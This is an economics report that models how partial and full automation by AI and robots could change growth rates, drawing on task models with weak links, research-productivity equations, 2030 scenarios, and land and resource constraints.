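An economy in which machines do every job can grow very fast, but for a long time machines may do only some jobs. Economists study this stage with a task model, in which production requires many different tasks. Joseph Zeira published an early version in 1998, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the approach to AI in 2019. In the model, people can do every task, while capital can do only a fraction b of them. The tasks are also poor substitutes for one another, just as taking orders faster in a restaurant doesn't make up for a shortage of cooks.

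Economists call such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reproduces Charles Jones's example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 by one faulty rubber seal.

### The ceiling on output

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Firms spread their capital evenly over the tasks machines can do, so each of those tasks gets K/b. They spread their workers over the other tasks, which get L/(1−b) each. At this elasticity, 1/Y is the average of 1 divided by the amount of each task, so output is

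Y = 1/[b²/K + (1−b)²/L]

With unlimited capital, the first term disappears and output is L/(1−b)². One unit of labour can then produce at most 4 if machines can do half of the tasks, and at most 100 if they can do 90 per cent. The table shows output with one unit of labour.

| Share of tasks machines can do | 10 units of capital | 100 units | 1,000 units | Unlimited capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
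| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | no limit |

In Korinek and Suh's model, output with 10 units of capital is the same whether machines can do 90 per cent of the tasks or all of them. If b is the share of tasks machines can do, and capital per worker is below b/(1−b), which is 9 when b is 0.9, there are too few machines for all those tasks. Some people therefore work on them as well, and output equals capital plus labour (K + L), just as under full automation. An extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine. Once capital per worker passes that level, people are scarce again and each additional machine adds less output than the one before.

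Partial automation can therefore produce the same growth as full automation for a while. Suppose capital starts at three times labour and grows by 18 per cent a year. Capital passes the limit after about seven years if machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, and after 21 years if they can do 99 per cent.

After that, growth continues only if b keeps rising. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the ceiling rises by about 2 per cent a year. Labour remains the bottleneck, because 10 per cent more workers raise the ceiling by 10 per cent whether machines do half or 99 per cent of the tasks.

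### Automation since 1950

Growth of 2 per cent a year may already be the result of this process. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated how much American productivity growth depended on machines taking over tasks. In their model, a firm automates a task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply than people. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep getting better at the task, while people hardly improve. Jones and Tonetti doubt, for example, that today's graduates, without a computer, would write much better essays than the graduates of 1950.

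The researchers used official data on output, capital and labour in American private business from 1950 to 2023. No statistics show which tasks machines did, so they asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the years. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks people still did.

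Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. They conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared.

This result depends heavily on the AI tool's estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the argument that automation drove most growth would fail. The result is less sensitive to the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss is still at least 57 per cent. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. The abstract of a February draft, which Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces, put the gap at 5 points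 or more, while the March version puts it at 3 or more across all the industries they studied.

The evidence that tasks are poor substitutes is firmer. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it became cheaper.

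This evidence shows what happens when machines get much better at tasks they already do. AI could also increase the number of tasks machines can do, and the history of computing is a weaker guide to that. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links.

### If machines did all cognitive work

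Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. The gain is

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks and σ is the elasticity between tasks. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 2 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent if it is 0.3. For cognitive work they assume a share of a third, which is half of all pay. With σ at 0.3, unlimited free cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

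But the formula holds the output of every other task fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. This assumption makes little difference for software, but a large one when machines replace half of all human work. If everyone found work in the remaining human tasks and did it as well as the people already there, GDP in the same model would rise by 48 per cent. It would rise by 169 per cent if investors also added capital until its return was back to normal.

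In this best case, the long-run gain depends only on the elasticity and on how much of today's human work machines take over.

| Share of human work that machines do at no cost | GDP multiplied by (elasticity 0.5) | GDP multiplied by (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| One half | 4 | 2.7 |
| 62% | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 16 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 100 | 27 |

The test for a break with the Industrial Age is growth of 10 per cent a year for two decades, which would multiply income by 6.7. About 62 per cent of American employees work in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. If machines did all of that work, the economy could barely pass the test with an elasticity of 0.5, and would fail with 0.3. Korinek estimates that purely cognitive work makes up 10 to 20 per cent of the economy. That corresponds to no more than a third of human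 work, which is far too little to pass at either elasticity.

Even a pass would meet only the growth test. As cognitive work became almost free, people would spend a negligible share of their income on it. Once capital had adjusted, workers in the remaining tasks would receive about the same share of income as all workers do today, and they would still be the bottleneck.

### How quickly machines would have to take over tasks

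Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. The delay depends on how fast that happens. In the long run, if people do not get better at their own tasks, output per person grows at

g = x/(1−σ)

where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With an elasticity of 0.3 and the historical rate of 1.7 per cent, this gives growth of 2.4 per cent, close to the industrial rate. Growth of 10 per cent would require machines to take over almost 7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, or about 5 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5. According to Jones and Tonetti, the computer industry, which automated faster than any other they studied, averaged 4.2 per cent between 1987 and 2017.

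Jones and Tonetti used these two historical rates to simulate the future. In their simulations, higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If the whole economy continues as American business has since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than with constant growth. If all industries instead automate as the computer industry did, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

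They also varied whether machines can ever do the last few tasks. If machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. When businesses automate at their historical pace, the two paths look the same for 75 years, so several decades of growth data might not show whether some tasks will always need people.

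The slow simulation is close to the dividing line between growth that settles down and growth that explodes. Jones and Tonetti put that line at roughly 1.75 per cent of remaining tasks automated a year, just above the historical estimate of 1.7. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the AI tool's estimates. Which side of the line the economy is on matters little for the next few decades, because growth near the line changes very slowly on either side.

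In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. The fastest scenario the post cites, from another draft of Jones's paper, reaches 13 per cent. Bayesian Investor expects automation earlier than Jones assumes. Past rates of automation can't settle this disagreement, because they come from machines designed for particular tasks. A system that can learn most tasks could take them over much faster, although firms would still have to reorganise their work around it.

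### Four paths for automation

Korinek and Suh also start from weak links, but their scenarios differ in how difficult the hardest human tasks are. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In these scenarios, the difficulty of the tasks machines can do grows exponentially, as computing power has.

- Under business as usual, there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year but never finish. Output grows at about the pace of the past century.
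- In the baseline AGI scenario, human tasks have a maximum difficulty, because the brain's computing power is finite. Machines can do everything after 20 years.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, they can do everything after five years.
- In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over a large batch of tasks, such as cognitive work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains.

In both of Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, output growth approaches 18 per cent a year once automation is complete, given their assumptions about saving and the productivity of machines. They describe growth in these scenarios as ten times as fast as under business as usual, especially in the aggressive one.

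The fourth scenario most closely resembles AI without capable robots. At first there are too few machines for all the tasks they can do, so people are no longer scarce and the economy behaves as if automation were complete. Once investment has supplied enough machines, people become scarce again, and further growth depends on how quickly the tasks that machines still can't do are automated.

Korinek and Suh chose the 20-year and five-year dates to match a prediction by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the scenarios are not evidence of when full automation will arrive. They show how the outcome depends on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. Society might also reserve some tasks for people, such as those of judges and priests, and these could continue to limit growth even if machines could do them.

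### Scenarios up to 2030

A more recent model uses measurements of how people use AI today. In a September 2026 working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for the American economy but assign them no probabilities. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 per cent a year.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
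|---|---|---|---|
| Human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

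The scenarios differ so widely mainly because the differences in three assumptions multiply. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 2.5 times as much work as in the modest one, people use it for three times the share of that work, and the gain from each use, measured in logarithms, is about 2.7 times as large. The direct effect on productivity is therefore 20 times as large.

Investment adds to the difference. In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity is 13 per cent higher than without AI, but GDP is 32 per cent higher because the capital stock is also 56 per cent larger. The gain in GDP falls to 21 per cent if investors respond less to higher returns, and rises to 43 per cent if they supply as much capital as firms want at the normal return. Faster research contributes very little by 2030.

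All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. AI could then affect 14 per cent of human work, and people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 per cent of all work. Reaching 30 per cent three and a half years later would take a roughly twentyfold increase. Machines would take over 8 to 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, about twice the computer industry's historical rate and five times that of American business as a whole. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so no one can tell from the data available in 2026 which one is closest.

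The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 here, compared with 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's model. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates range from below one to above one. If the elasticity were above one, human tasks would no longer cap output.

They leave out rapid progress in robotics, so AI can never affect more than the 62 per cent of work in cognitive occupations. With the elasticity they use, GDP could reach at most about seven times its level without AI, even if cognitive machines cost nothing. If growth continued at the extreme scenario's rate after 2030, the economy would reach this limit within about 12 years, and growth would probably slow well before then. Growth of 15 per cent a year could last two decades only if robots began to take over physical work as well.

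### How long physical work could delay growth

Capable robots may take longer to arrive than Korinek assumes, mainly because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. Walking across a cluttered room or picking up a cup can take a machine far more computation than solving a mathematical problem.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, modelled a simple economy with one cognitive task and one physical task. In this model, a machine needs ten million times as much computing to replace an hour of physical work as an hour of cognitive work, and the supply of computing grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines could then do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years, but all the physical work only after 92 years.

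The 80-year gap depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong. The estimates Bara cites imply that physical tasks need between 100 and ten million times as much computing as cognitive ones. With a factor of 100, the gap shrinks to 23 years. If the supply of computing doubled every year, the gap would be 23 years with a factor of ten million and less than seven years with a factor of 100. Robots also need hands, motors and batteries that are cheap and reliable enough to replace people.

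In Bara's example, the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is one, so output can keep growing without a ceiling even before robots replace people in physical work. With equal weights on the two tasks, output grows about half as fast as computing, or roughly 10 per cent a year, and workers receive half of all income. If the elasticity were 0.5, output would approach a ceiling once cognitive work was plentiful. A delay in robots therefore matters much more if physical and cognitive work are poor substitutes.

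### When labour would behave like land

English growth rose while land was still important, because factories needed little land and their output added to farm output. People still needed food, but doubling their use of cloth and iron did not double the amount of food they needed.

A partial release from labour could work in the same way if machines could make whole products without human help and people were content to buy more of those instead of things that need human work. Haircuts or childcare might then stay expensive without holding back the production of houses, cars and medicines. But if every product still needed some human work, such as deciding what to build, repairing the machines or taking legal responsibility, making the other steps cheaper would raise output only up to the ceiling, as in the task model.

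The low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today suggests that labour is much harder to do without than land was in the farm-and-factory model. But this elasticity reflects an economy in which machines do only some of the tasks needed to make almost any product. It could rise if AI systems and robots learned to run entire production lines.

Even then, if labour's output elasticity declined only as much as land's did, growth in income per person would not reach 10 per cent a year. Suppose labour's elasticity fell from 0.6 to 0.3, about the same proportional decline as land's in the century after 1760, and that of machines rose by the same amount. If productivity kept growing at 1.2 per cent a year, long-run growth in income per person would only double, from 2 per cent to 4. To reach 10 per cent, labour's elasticity would have to fall to 0.12, unless AI also made productivity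 grow faster.

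## What automating research adds to productivity growth

AI could also make productivity grow faster by doing research. In the last example, with labour's elasticity at 0.3, income per person would grow by 10 per cent a year if productivity grew by 3 per cent a year instead of 1.2.

Machines that make goods and machines that do research raise output in different ways. A robot that builds houses adds only the houses it builds, whereas a program that discovers a cheaper way to build lowers the cost of every later house. In Korinek's third formula, the robot is part of M, and the discovery raises A.

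### How much harder ideas are to find

Growth models usually describe research with an equation of the form

g_A = ν A^(−β) R^λ

where R is research effort, such as the number of researchers (human or machine), and ν is a constant.

The parameter λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers double productivity growth. If λ is 0.5, they raise growth by only 41 per cent, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. β measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is 3, the same researchers achieve only an eighth of the old growth rate once productivity has doubled. Kremer's population equation is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is zero.

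When β is above zero, steady productivity growth requires ever more research effort. In the long run, productivity grows at λ/β times the growth rate of that effort.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated this ratio by comparing American productivity growth with spending on research and other intellectual property, adjusted for the wages of skilled workers. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold, while productivity growth per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 41. The United States therefore had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. With λ set at 1, the paper estimated β at 3.4. Later papers use 3.1, from the published version, so λ/β is about a third.

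The estimates differ widely between fields. The last column shows how much research effort would have to increase to keep the growth rate the same after productivity doubled.

| What improves | β (with λ at 1) | Increase in effort needed |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 14 to 79 times |
| Sales of listed companies | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
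| Density of computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times |

The figure for chips is consistent with another finding by Bloom and colleagues, that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density grew by about 35 per cent a year over that period, which is a large return on 18 times the effort.

Research productivity fell for single crops and in more than 85 per cent of the companies in the sample. These declines count against some economists' argument that research is as productive as ever and that total effort grows only because researchers spread out over more and more products.

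### If machines do research but people still make the goods

Suppose AI makes research effort ten times as large overnight and keeps it there. With λ at 1 and β at 3, productivity growth jumps from 1 per cent a year to 10 per cent. It then falls to 2.5 per cent after ten years and is back at 1 per cent after 30, when productivity has slightly more than doubled.

The long-run gain depends only on λ/β, but how quickly it arrives depends on λ and β separately. Trammell and Korinek point out that whether both are high or both are low cannot be determined from the data. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1.5, growth rises only to 3.2 per cent and takes about 46 years to return to 1 per cent.

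Higher productivity also raises output, which pays for more research machines. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest version, output and the number of machines both rise in proportion to A, so the equation becomes

g_A ∝ A^(λ−β)

With research automated, doubling productivity cuts its growth to a quarter of the old rate instead of an eighth, but growth still fades if the population is constant. If the population grows, long-run productivity growth rises from a third of the population's growth rate to a half. Automating research alone would make growth explosive only if λ exceeded β.

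That is possible because the estimate of a third comes from human researchers. People can run many copies of the most capable AI system, whereas expanding a human research workforce means hiring less able people. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Ekerdt and Wu that corrects for this and puts λ/β at about three-fifths, which is still well below one. A large AI system might also combine more ideas at once than a human brain can.

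The temporary boost could still be very large. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. This capacity had been doubling about every ten months. If research effort kept doubling at that pace, it would eventually support productivity growth of around 30 per cent a year under the research equation.

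Higher spending could not sustain such an increase for long. The United States spends just under 2 per cent of GDP on information-processing equipment. Raising that tenfold would take almost a fifth of GDP but provide only 3.3 doublings, or less than three years of growth at the recent pace. After that, most of the increase would have to come from better chips and software.

A much smaller increase in research effort could be enough if machines also took over part of production. With labour's elasticity at 0.3, productivity growth of 3 per cent a year for two decades would pass the growth test for the end of the Industrial Age, without explosive growth. To sustain that rate, research effort would have to reach about 15 times its present level by the end of the two decades if λ is 1, or 37 times if λ is 0.5.

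### When machines make the goods as well

If machines do research and much of production, the feedback is stronger. Suppose the number of workers is constant and output is

Y = A K^α

where α now covers all machines, including those that replace workers. If people invest a constant share of output, capital eventually grows in proportion to output, so

K ∝ A K^α, and therefore K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

With α at 0.5, for example, a doubling of productivity eventually quadruples output, because the additional output pays for additional machines, which produce still more. If research effort grows in line with the number of machines, we can put K in place of R in the research equation:

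g_A ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Productivity growth keeps accelerating if the exponent is positive, which means

λ/(1−α) > β

The table uses a λ of 1 and a β of 3.

| Output elasticity of machines (α) | λ/(1−α) | Productivity growth after productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 times the old rate |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.7 times |
| 0.67 | 3 | unchanged |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 times |
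| 0.9 | 10 | 128 times |

The dividing line is a capital share of income of two-thirds, or 0.68 if β is 3.1, which matches Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold. Capital's share today is about 0.4. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one, machines would have to take over all research and about 44 per cent of the human work in production to reach the line. They would also reach it by taking over about 64 per cent of the tasks in both research and production.

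After the line is crossed, growth accelerates slowly at first. With α at 0.8 and productivity growth starting at 1 per cent a year, that rate takes 25 years to double to 2 per cent. The equation then predicts infinite productivity after only another 25 years. If machines can do everything in production, so that α is 1, research makes growth accelerate however large β is.

### Better chips and software as a shortcut

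A single β for the whole economy doesn't show that research on chips and software, the fields that matter most to AI, has had unusually high returns. These fields matter because the number of AI workers depends on how many chips people build, how fast the chips are and how efficiently the software uses them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues (2026) modelled an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research and computing power.

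In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their results, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that growth would become explosive if AI did more than 13 per cent of tasks in every sector. A uniform share of 8 per cent would double long-run growth.

A rough calculation shows why the threshold can be so low. Trammell and Korinek put λ/β at about 5 for chips and somewhat above 1 for software, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year. Suppose AI does a share f of all tasks and the supply of AI workers rises by 1 per cent.

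- Effort in chip research rises by f per cent, so chips eventually improve by 5f per cent.
- Software improves by about f per cent, taking its ratio as 1.
- Output rises by about 1.6f per cent once other research and ordinary investment have responded, and pays for that many more chips.

Together, these changes increase the supply of AI workers by about 7.6f per cent, so each increase leads to a larger one if f is above 13 per cent.

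Chips account for two-thirds of this effect. The ratio of 5 is based on the assumption that chipmakers gained nothing from research in other industries, which is doubtful. If the ratio were 1, the threshold would rise to 28 per cent.

Davidson and colleagues also simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks everywhere else. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. They call the calculation illustrative, and it leaves out weak links by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one.

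This omission seems to matter, because Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over almost half of all tasks in American business between 1950 and 2023, yet growth did not accelerate. Davidson and colleagues agree that weak links are important and that, because of them, each extra AI worker would add less than the last. But they find that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough, so the result depends less on passing the 13 per cent threshold than on how quickly automation continues afterwards.

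### Why the 2030 scenarios show so little effect

In the extreme scenario in the September 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues, AI takes over 27 per cent of human work by 2030, twice that threshold. Yet faster research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI.

One reason is that they set the research budget as a share of GDP that does not depend on AI, so a 32 per cent rise in GDP raises research effort by 32 per cent. Without AI, the stock of ideas grows by 1.67 per cent a year, and the extra effort adds at most about half a percentage point to that rate. Most of the rise in GDP also comes late in the period, so the additional ideas have little time to accumulate. If research effort stayed 32 per cent higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 per cent larger.

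New ideas in this model also do not improve AI. Korinek and colleagues instead build AI improvements into each scenario, including any from AI systems improving themselves. They say their estimate of research's effect is probably a lower bound. The model is informative about the next few years if AI mainly gives researchers a larger budget, but it cannot be used to test whether better AI speeds up research that improves AI further.

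### Experiments, data and profits

More AI researchers may not help much if they lack computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research. They are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but the elasticity of substitution is close to zero in a version that accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. In that case, a thousand times as many researchers with twice the computing power would make at most twice the progress. Data on both inputs are scarce, so it is hard to tell which version is more accurate.

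Some research tasks may also still need people. If AI could do 90 per cent of research tasks and the elasticity between tasks were 0.5, the ceiling from the task model would limit research effort to 100 times what people could achieve alone. With λ/β at a third, research effort at that ceiling would eventually make productivity 4.6 times as high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. Greater efficiency lets AI do more of the work it can already do on the same chips, which leaves the ceiling unchanged, while greater capability raises the ceiling by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do.

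*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data and the computing power for training to the possible bottlenecks. Trammell and Korinek argue more broadly that engineers learn a lot from seeing how products perform in use, and that an AI system cannot work all of this out in advance. If research depends on such data, the economy's output may limit the pace of research even if virtual researchers are plentiful.

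Some research steps also have to happen in order, because researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next. Trammell and Korinek discuss models in which this limits how fast productivity can grow, however many researchers there are. Automating research could then raise growth to that limit but not beyond it, unless better technology also shortened the experiments.

The last obstacle is that companies may not recover what they spend on research. A company that invents a better process profits from it only until a competitor invents an even better one. If it needs five years of profits to recover its costs and expects a rival to overtake it in one, it will not invest. In some models this keeps innovation slow even when research is cheap and easy to expand. In one that Trammell and Korinek cite, automating part of research reduces growth. The argument applies most clearly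 to research that companies fund in the hope of profit. Governments could fund research that would be unprofitable for a private company, and cheaper research also lowers the costs a company has to recover.

### Proofs and programs, laboratories and trials

AI has gone furthest in research whose results computers can check. Software can verify each step of a formal proof, and developers can test many programs within minutes, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and keep those that work. Davidson and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up their own research. Much of that research consists of writing and testing software.

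*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that this advantage will be largest in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. It predicts a smaller advantage in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

AI can speed up drug design more than drug testing. It can predict the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers design drugs, but doctors still have to test the drugs on patients. Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven to test. If AI made the design instant, the drug would arrive after seven years instead of ten, so development would be only 1.4 times as fast. Companies could test more candidates at once, but they would need more patients, clinics and money. Robots could prepare samples and run equipment day and night, but they could not shorten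 a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* nevertheless argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If a century of progress means productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 100 years, the research equation implies that research effort would have to reach roughly 200 times its present level by the end of the decade with λ at 1 and β at 3. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1.5, it would have to reach roughly 2,000 times. Effort that doubled every ten months would pass both figures within ten years, so a shortage of researchers, human or artificial, would not rule out the prediction, but slow experiments could.

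## Whether land, energy and materials become the next limit

Even if machines did all the work, including research, they would still need somewhere to stand, energy to run on and materials to build with. Korinek's third formula leaves these inputs out. We can add them back by writing the output of a fully automated economy as

Y = A K^(1−τ) Z^τ

where K covers all machines, including those that replace workers, and Z covers everything people cannot make more of, called land for short. Human labour is negligible next to the work of the machines.

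If people invest a constant share of output, output and the stock of machines eventually grow at the same rate g. Land does not grow, so

g = g_A + (1−τ)g, and therefore g = g_A/τ

Suppose τ is 0.05. A 1 per cent rise in productivity raises output by 1 per cent, which pays for 1 per cent more machines. These raise output by a further 0.95 per cent, which pays for more machines, and so on until output has risen by 20 per cent in total. If τ is 0.5, each round is half as large as the one before, and output rises by only 2 per cent in total.

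The same reasoning applies to today's economy, where labour is the input that does not grow with output. The table assumes that the number of workers stays constant and productivity grows by 1 per cent a year.

| Economy | Elasticity of the fixed input | Long-run growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's, with α at one-third | 0.67 (labour) | 1.5 |
| Fully automated | 0.5 (land) | 2 |
| Fully automated | 0.1 (land) | 10 |
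| Fully automated | 0.05 (land) | 20 |

Automation would therefore hardly raise long-run growth if land were as important as it was in England before 1760. The large increase depends on machines replacing labour and on land mattering little. Trammell and Korinek, who derive the same formula, use a land share of 5 per cent.

### The Malthusian formula with machines in place of people

The population in the Malthusian model also grows at the rate g_A/τ. Better technology supports more machines, as better farming once supported more people, until output per machine returns to its long-run level. Output per human keeps rising because the number of humans does not grow in step with the number of machines.

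Land also becomes the limiting factor again under the test from the start of the report. Ten per cent more land would eventually raise output by 10 per cent, although the immediate gain would be only 0.5 per cent if τ is 0.05.

Korinek's conclusion about labour still holds after this change to the model, but the claim that no fixed factor would hold back growth does not. AGI and capable robots would end the Industrial Age by returning the economy to an older structure, in which it can produce more workers but not more land. Labour would have been the bottleneck only from the time higher output stopped leading to more people until machines could replace workers.

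The restored structure would still produce a very different economy. Before industrialisation, world productivity grew by roughly 0.04 per cent a year, which supports population growth of 0.08 per cent a year if τ is 0.5. If productivity instead grew by 1 per cent a year, 25 times as fast, and τ were 0.05, making the land constraint a tenth as strong, the supported growth rate would be 20 per cent a year.

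Higher output would also speed up the growth of the machine stock far more than higher income sped up population growth. If people invest 25 per cent of output and each unit of machine capital produces one unit of output a year, doubling output per machine raises the growth rate of the machine stock by 25 percentage points. When income doubled in England, population growth rose by about 0.6 percentage points.

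### Why 20 per cent is not a near-term forecast

Despite that response, the economy would approach its long-run growth rate very slowly. The gap between current output per machine and its long-run level closes at a rate of roughly

τ(g + δ)

a year, where δ is the rate at which machines wear out. With τ at 0.05, g at 20 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, this is 1.25 per cent a year, so it takes about 55 years to close half the gap. A small τ makes long-run growth fast and the approach to it slow for the same reason, which is that land has little effect on output until the number of machines has multiplied many times.

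The next table shows the path of growth in such an economy when people invest 25 per cent of output.

| Yearly output per unit of machine capital at the start | Growth at the start (% a year) | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 44 | 35 | 29 | 24 |

An economy that starts in the first row takes about 80 years to reach 10 per cent growth, while one that starts in the last row grows at more than 20 per cent for over a century. Land therefore matters much less to growth in the first few decades than saving and the speed at which machines can produce more machines.

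Without any productivity growth, land would eventually stop growth. In the first row, the stock of machines would grow about 27,000-fold before that happened, but with a τ of 0.5 it would grow less than threefold.

The formula also takes productivity growth as given. If machines did research too, their output elasticity of 0.95 would be far above the research equation's threshold of about two-thirds, so land of this kind would not prevent growth from accelerating.

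### Hanson's population of machines

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) described a Malthusian economy of machines more than two decades before Korinek compared the three ages. In Hanson's simplest model, output depends on labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, with elasticities of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. These add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs less than doubles output. The shortfall from 1 acts like a fixed factor with a τ of 0.23.

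General productivity grows by 1 per cent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 per cent, and computers halve in price every two years. At first, machines that could replace workers cost too much, and output grows by 4.3 per cent a year. Once the machines are cheap enough to be worth using, growth rises to 45 per cent a year and output doubles every 18 months.

Most of this growth comes from cheaper computers. With a τ of 0.23, productivity growth of 1 per cent supports output growth of only 4.3 per cent. The falling price of computers supplies the other 41 percentage points, because the same spending buys twice as many machine workers every two years.

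The number of machine workers more than doubles each year, so output per machine worker halves every two years. The cost of building a machine worker keeps falling, and it plays a role similar to the cost of raising a child in Ashraf and Galor's Malthusian model.

Hanson called the parameter values conservative, and in one respect they are, since a τ of 0.23 is several times today's natural-resource share. But the model assumes that new capital becomes productive immediately and never wears out, and it leaves open whether people would save enough. With these values, capital would have to earn a return of more than about 33 per cent a year to leave any output for consumption after investment.

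Small changes in the model's assumptions have large effects on growth. If labour with an elasticity of 0.05 always had to be human, output would double every 27 months instead of 18. In a version where technology improves with experience, lowering the elasticity of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth no longer settles at a steady rate. This sensitivity makes the model more useful for showing how a machine population would behave than for forecasting its growth.

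### What natural resources earn today

The usual evidence that τ is small comes from the income of resource owners. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, estimated the share of world income that goes to owners of fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. The share has stayed below 5 per cent and was recently about 3 per cent. It has shown no trend since 1970, although the world's population has doubled.

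Capital and labour both grew much faster than the use of farmland, fresh water, timber or wild fish. If resources were hard to replace, their growing scarcity should have raised their share of income. In the model that Eden and Kuruc use, a steady share under these conditions implies an elasticity of substitution of about one between resources and other inputs, as the formula g_A/τ assumes.

The inference is weaker if technology has mainly improved the use of resources. Technology has kept labour's share of income fairly steady even though capital is a poor substitute for workers, and better seeds, engines and mines may have kept the resource share steady in the same way. In that case, the resource share could rise sharply if machines multiplied faster than people found ways to save energy and materials.

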